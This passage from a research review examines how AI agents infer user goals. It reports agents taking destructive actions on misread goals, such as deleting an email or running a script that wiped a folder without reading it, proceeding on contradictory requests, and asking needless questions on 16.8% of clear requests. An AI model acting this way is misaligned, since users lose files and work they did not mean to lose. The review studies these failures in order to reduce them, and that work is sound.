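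The block comparison favours MindZero, because its instructions explained that the person always picks up the nearer block first, a hint the untrained models didn't get. The large models also had to answer without extended reasoning, to keep up with the person. The household test is fairer, and the gap between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was small there. When 12 real people did the household tasks, MindZero made them 19.7% faster and Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The study is good evidence that training can bring a small model up to the level of a much larger one, but not that training makes the list of goals more complete.

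### When the assistant follows instructions

Many assistants now work on a computer and learn the goal mainly from a written request. Tests of these assistants are less relevant to inferring goals from actions, but they show a similar failure.

*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) separates two errors that software agents make. Suppose a user writes "take care of this email" and wants a reply. An agent that tries to reply but opens the calendar has chosen the wrong tool. An agent that decides the user wants the email gone and deletes it has used its tools correctly for the wrong goal. Checking whether each step fits the agent's own plan won't reveal the second error.

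Their system, published in June 2026, lists candidate goals with a confidence score for each. It asks the user a question if the top score is too low or too close to the next one. On 120 simulated office tasks, they compared it with a system that always accepts the top goal. The table gives averages over seven models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Nova Premier, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro.

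| Type of request | Wrong goal, always accepting the top one | Wrong goal, asking when unsure | Success when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could mean several things | 46.8% | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| Clear | 8.6% | 5.0% | 94.6% |
| Missing a detail, such as a recipient | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.6% |
| Needs a question before anything else | 10.0% | 0% | 100% |

When the researchers supplied the correct goal, the agents succeeded 99.5% of the time, so most of the failures came from choosing a goal, not from carrying it out. Along with the improvement, the system asked needless questions on 16.8% of the clear requests. Forcing an early choice of goal also hurt the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 97.5% of tasks when it could see all 32 tools and decide for itself, but on only 88.3% when it had to pursue the top goal. It succeeded on 100% when the system could ask questions.

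This is strong evidence for asking when several listed goals fit, but it doesn't show what happens when none does. A score of 99.6% for the mug and 0.4% for the plate would pass any reasonable threshold, whether for the top score or for its lead over the second. Suresh Babu and Shukla acknowledge that they tested a controlled set of candidate goals and didn't fully address goals outside it. The tools were also simulated, and the user's answer always settled the question.

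### Requests that can't be right

A contradictory request is a clear sign that the agent or the user has misunderstood something. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that operate a whole desktop computer act on such signs. In one example, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full permission to read and change them. The method defeats the purpose, so the agent should stop or ask.

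The researchers built 90 tasks of three kinds: requests that become harmful in context, ambiguous requests, and contradictory or impossible ones. They tested nine models in October 2025: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-11B, DeepSeek-R1, Computer-Use-Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On the contradictory or impossible tasks, the agents set out to fulfil the request 87.4% of the time, ranging from 70% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They finished the undesired action in only 28.9% of cases, largely because nearly half of these tasks were impossible. On the ambiguous tasks, they went ahead on their own assumptions 74% of the time. In one of these, the agents had to run a script to tidy a folder, and they often picked the one of two scripts that deleted all the files, because they went by its name and didn't read it.

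These rates don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use, because the researchers revised the tasks over many trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. Another language model judged the results, and it agreed with human judges 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. All nine models are now at least a year old. The tests do show that an agent can have plainly worded evidence that something is wrong and still carry on. Instructions to consider the context or to reflect before acting reduced the problem, but much of it remained. An assistant that infers goals from movements gets much weaker evidence that something is wrong than a self-contradictory request provides.

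### Letting the person edit the list

If a model's proposed goals can always omit something, the person could check them. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that inference alone can't fully establish what someone wants, because their priorities and constraints may leave no trace a system can see. They propose a lasting record of a person's goals at work that links each task to its larger purpose. The record marks which goals the person has endorsed and which the system has only inferred, and both can change over time.

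This proposal is untested, and it asks people for more attention than a robot arm that guesses the goal without asking. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people listing their own objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. A language model's suggestions could remind people of some of these, and people could add goals the model would not propose. For example, someone who sees "mug" and "plate" on the robot's list could cross out both and write "kettle".
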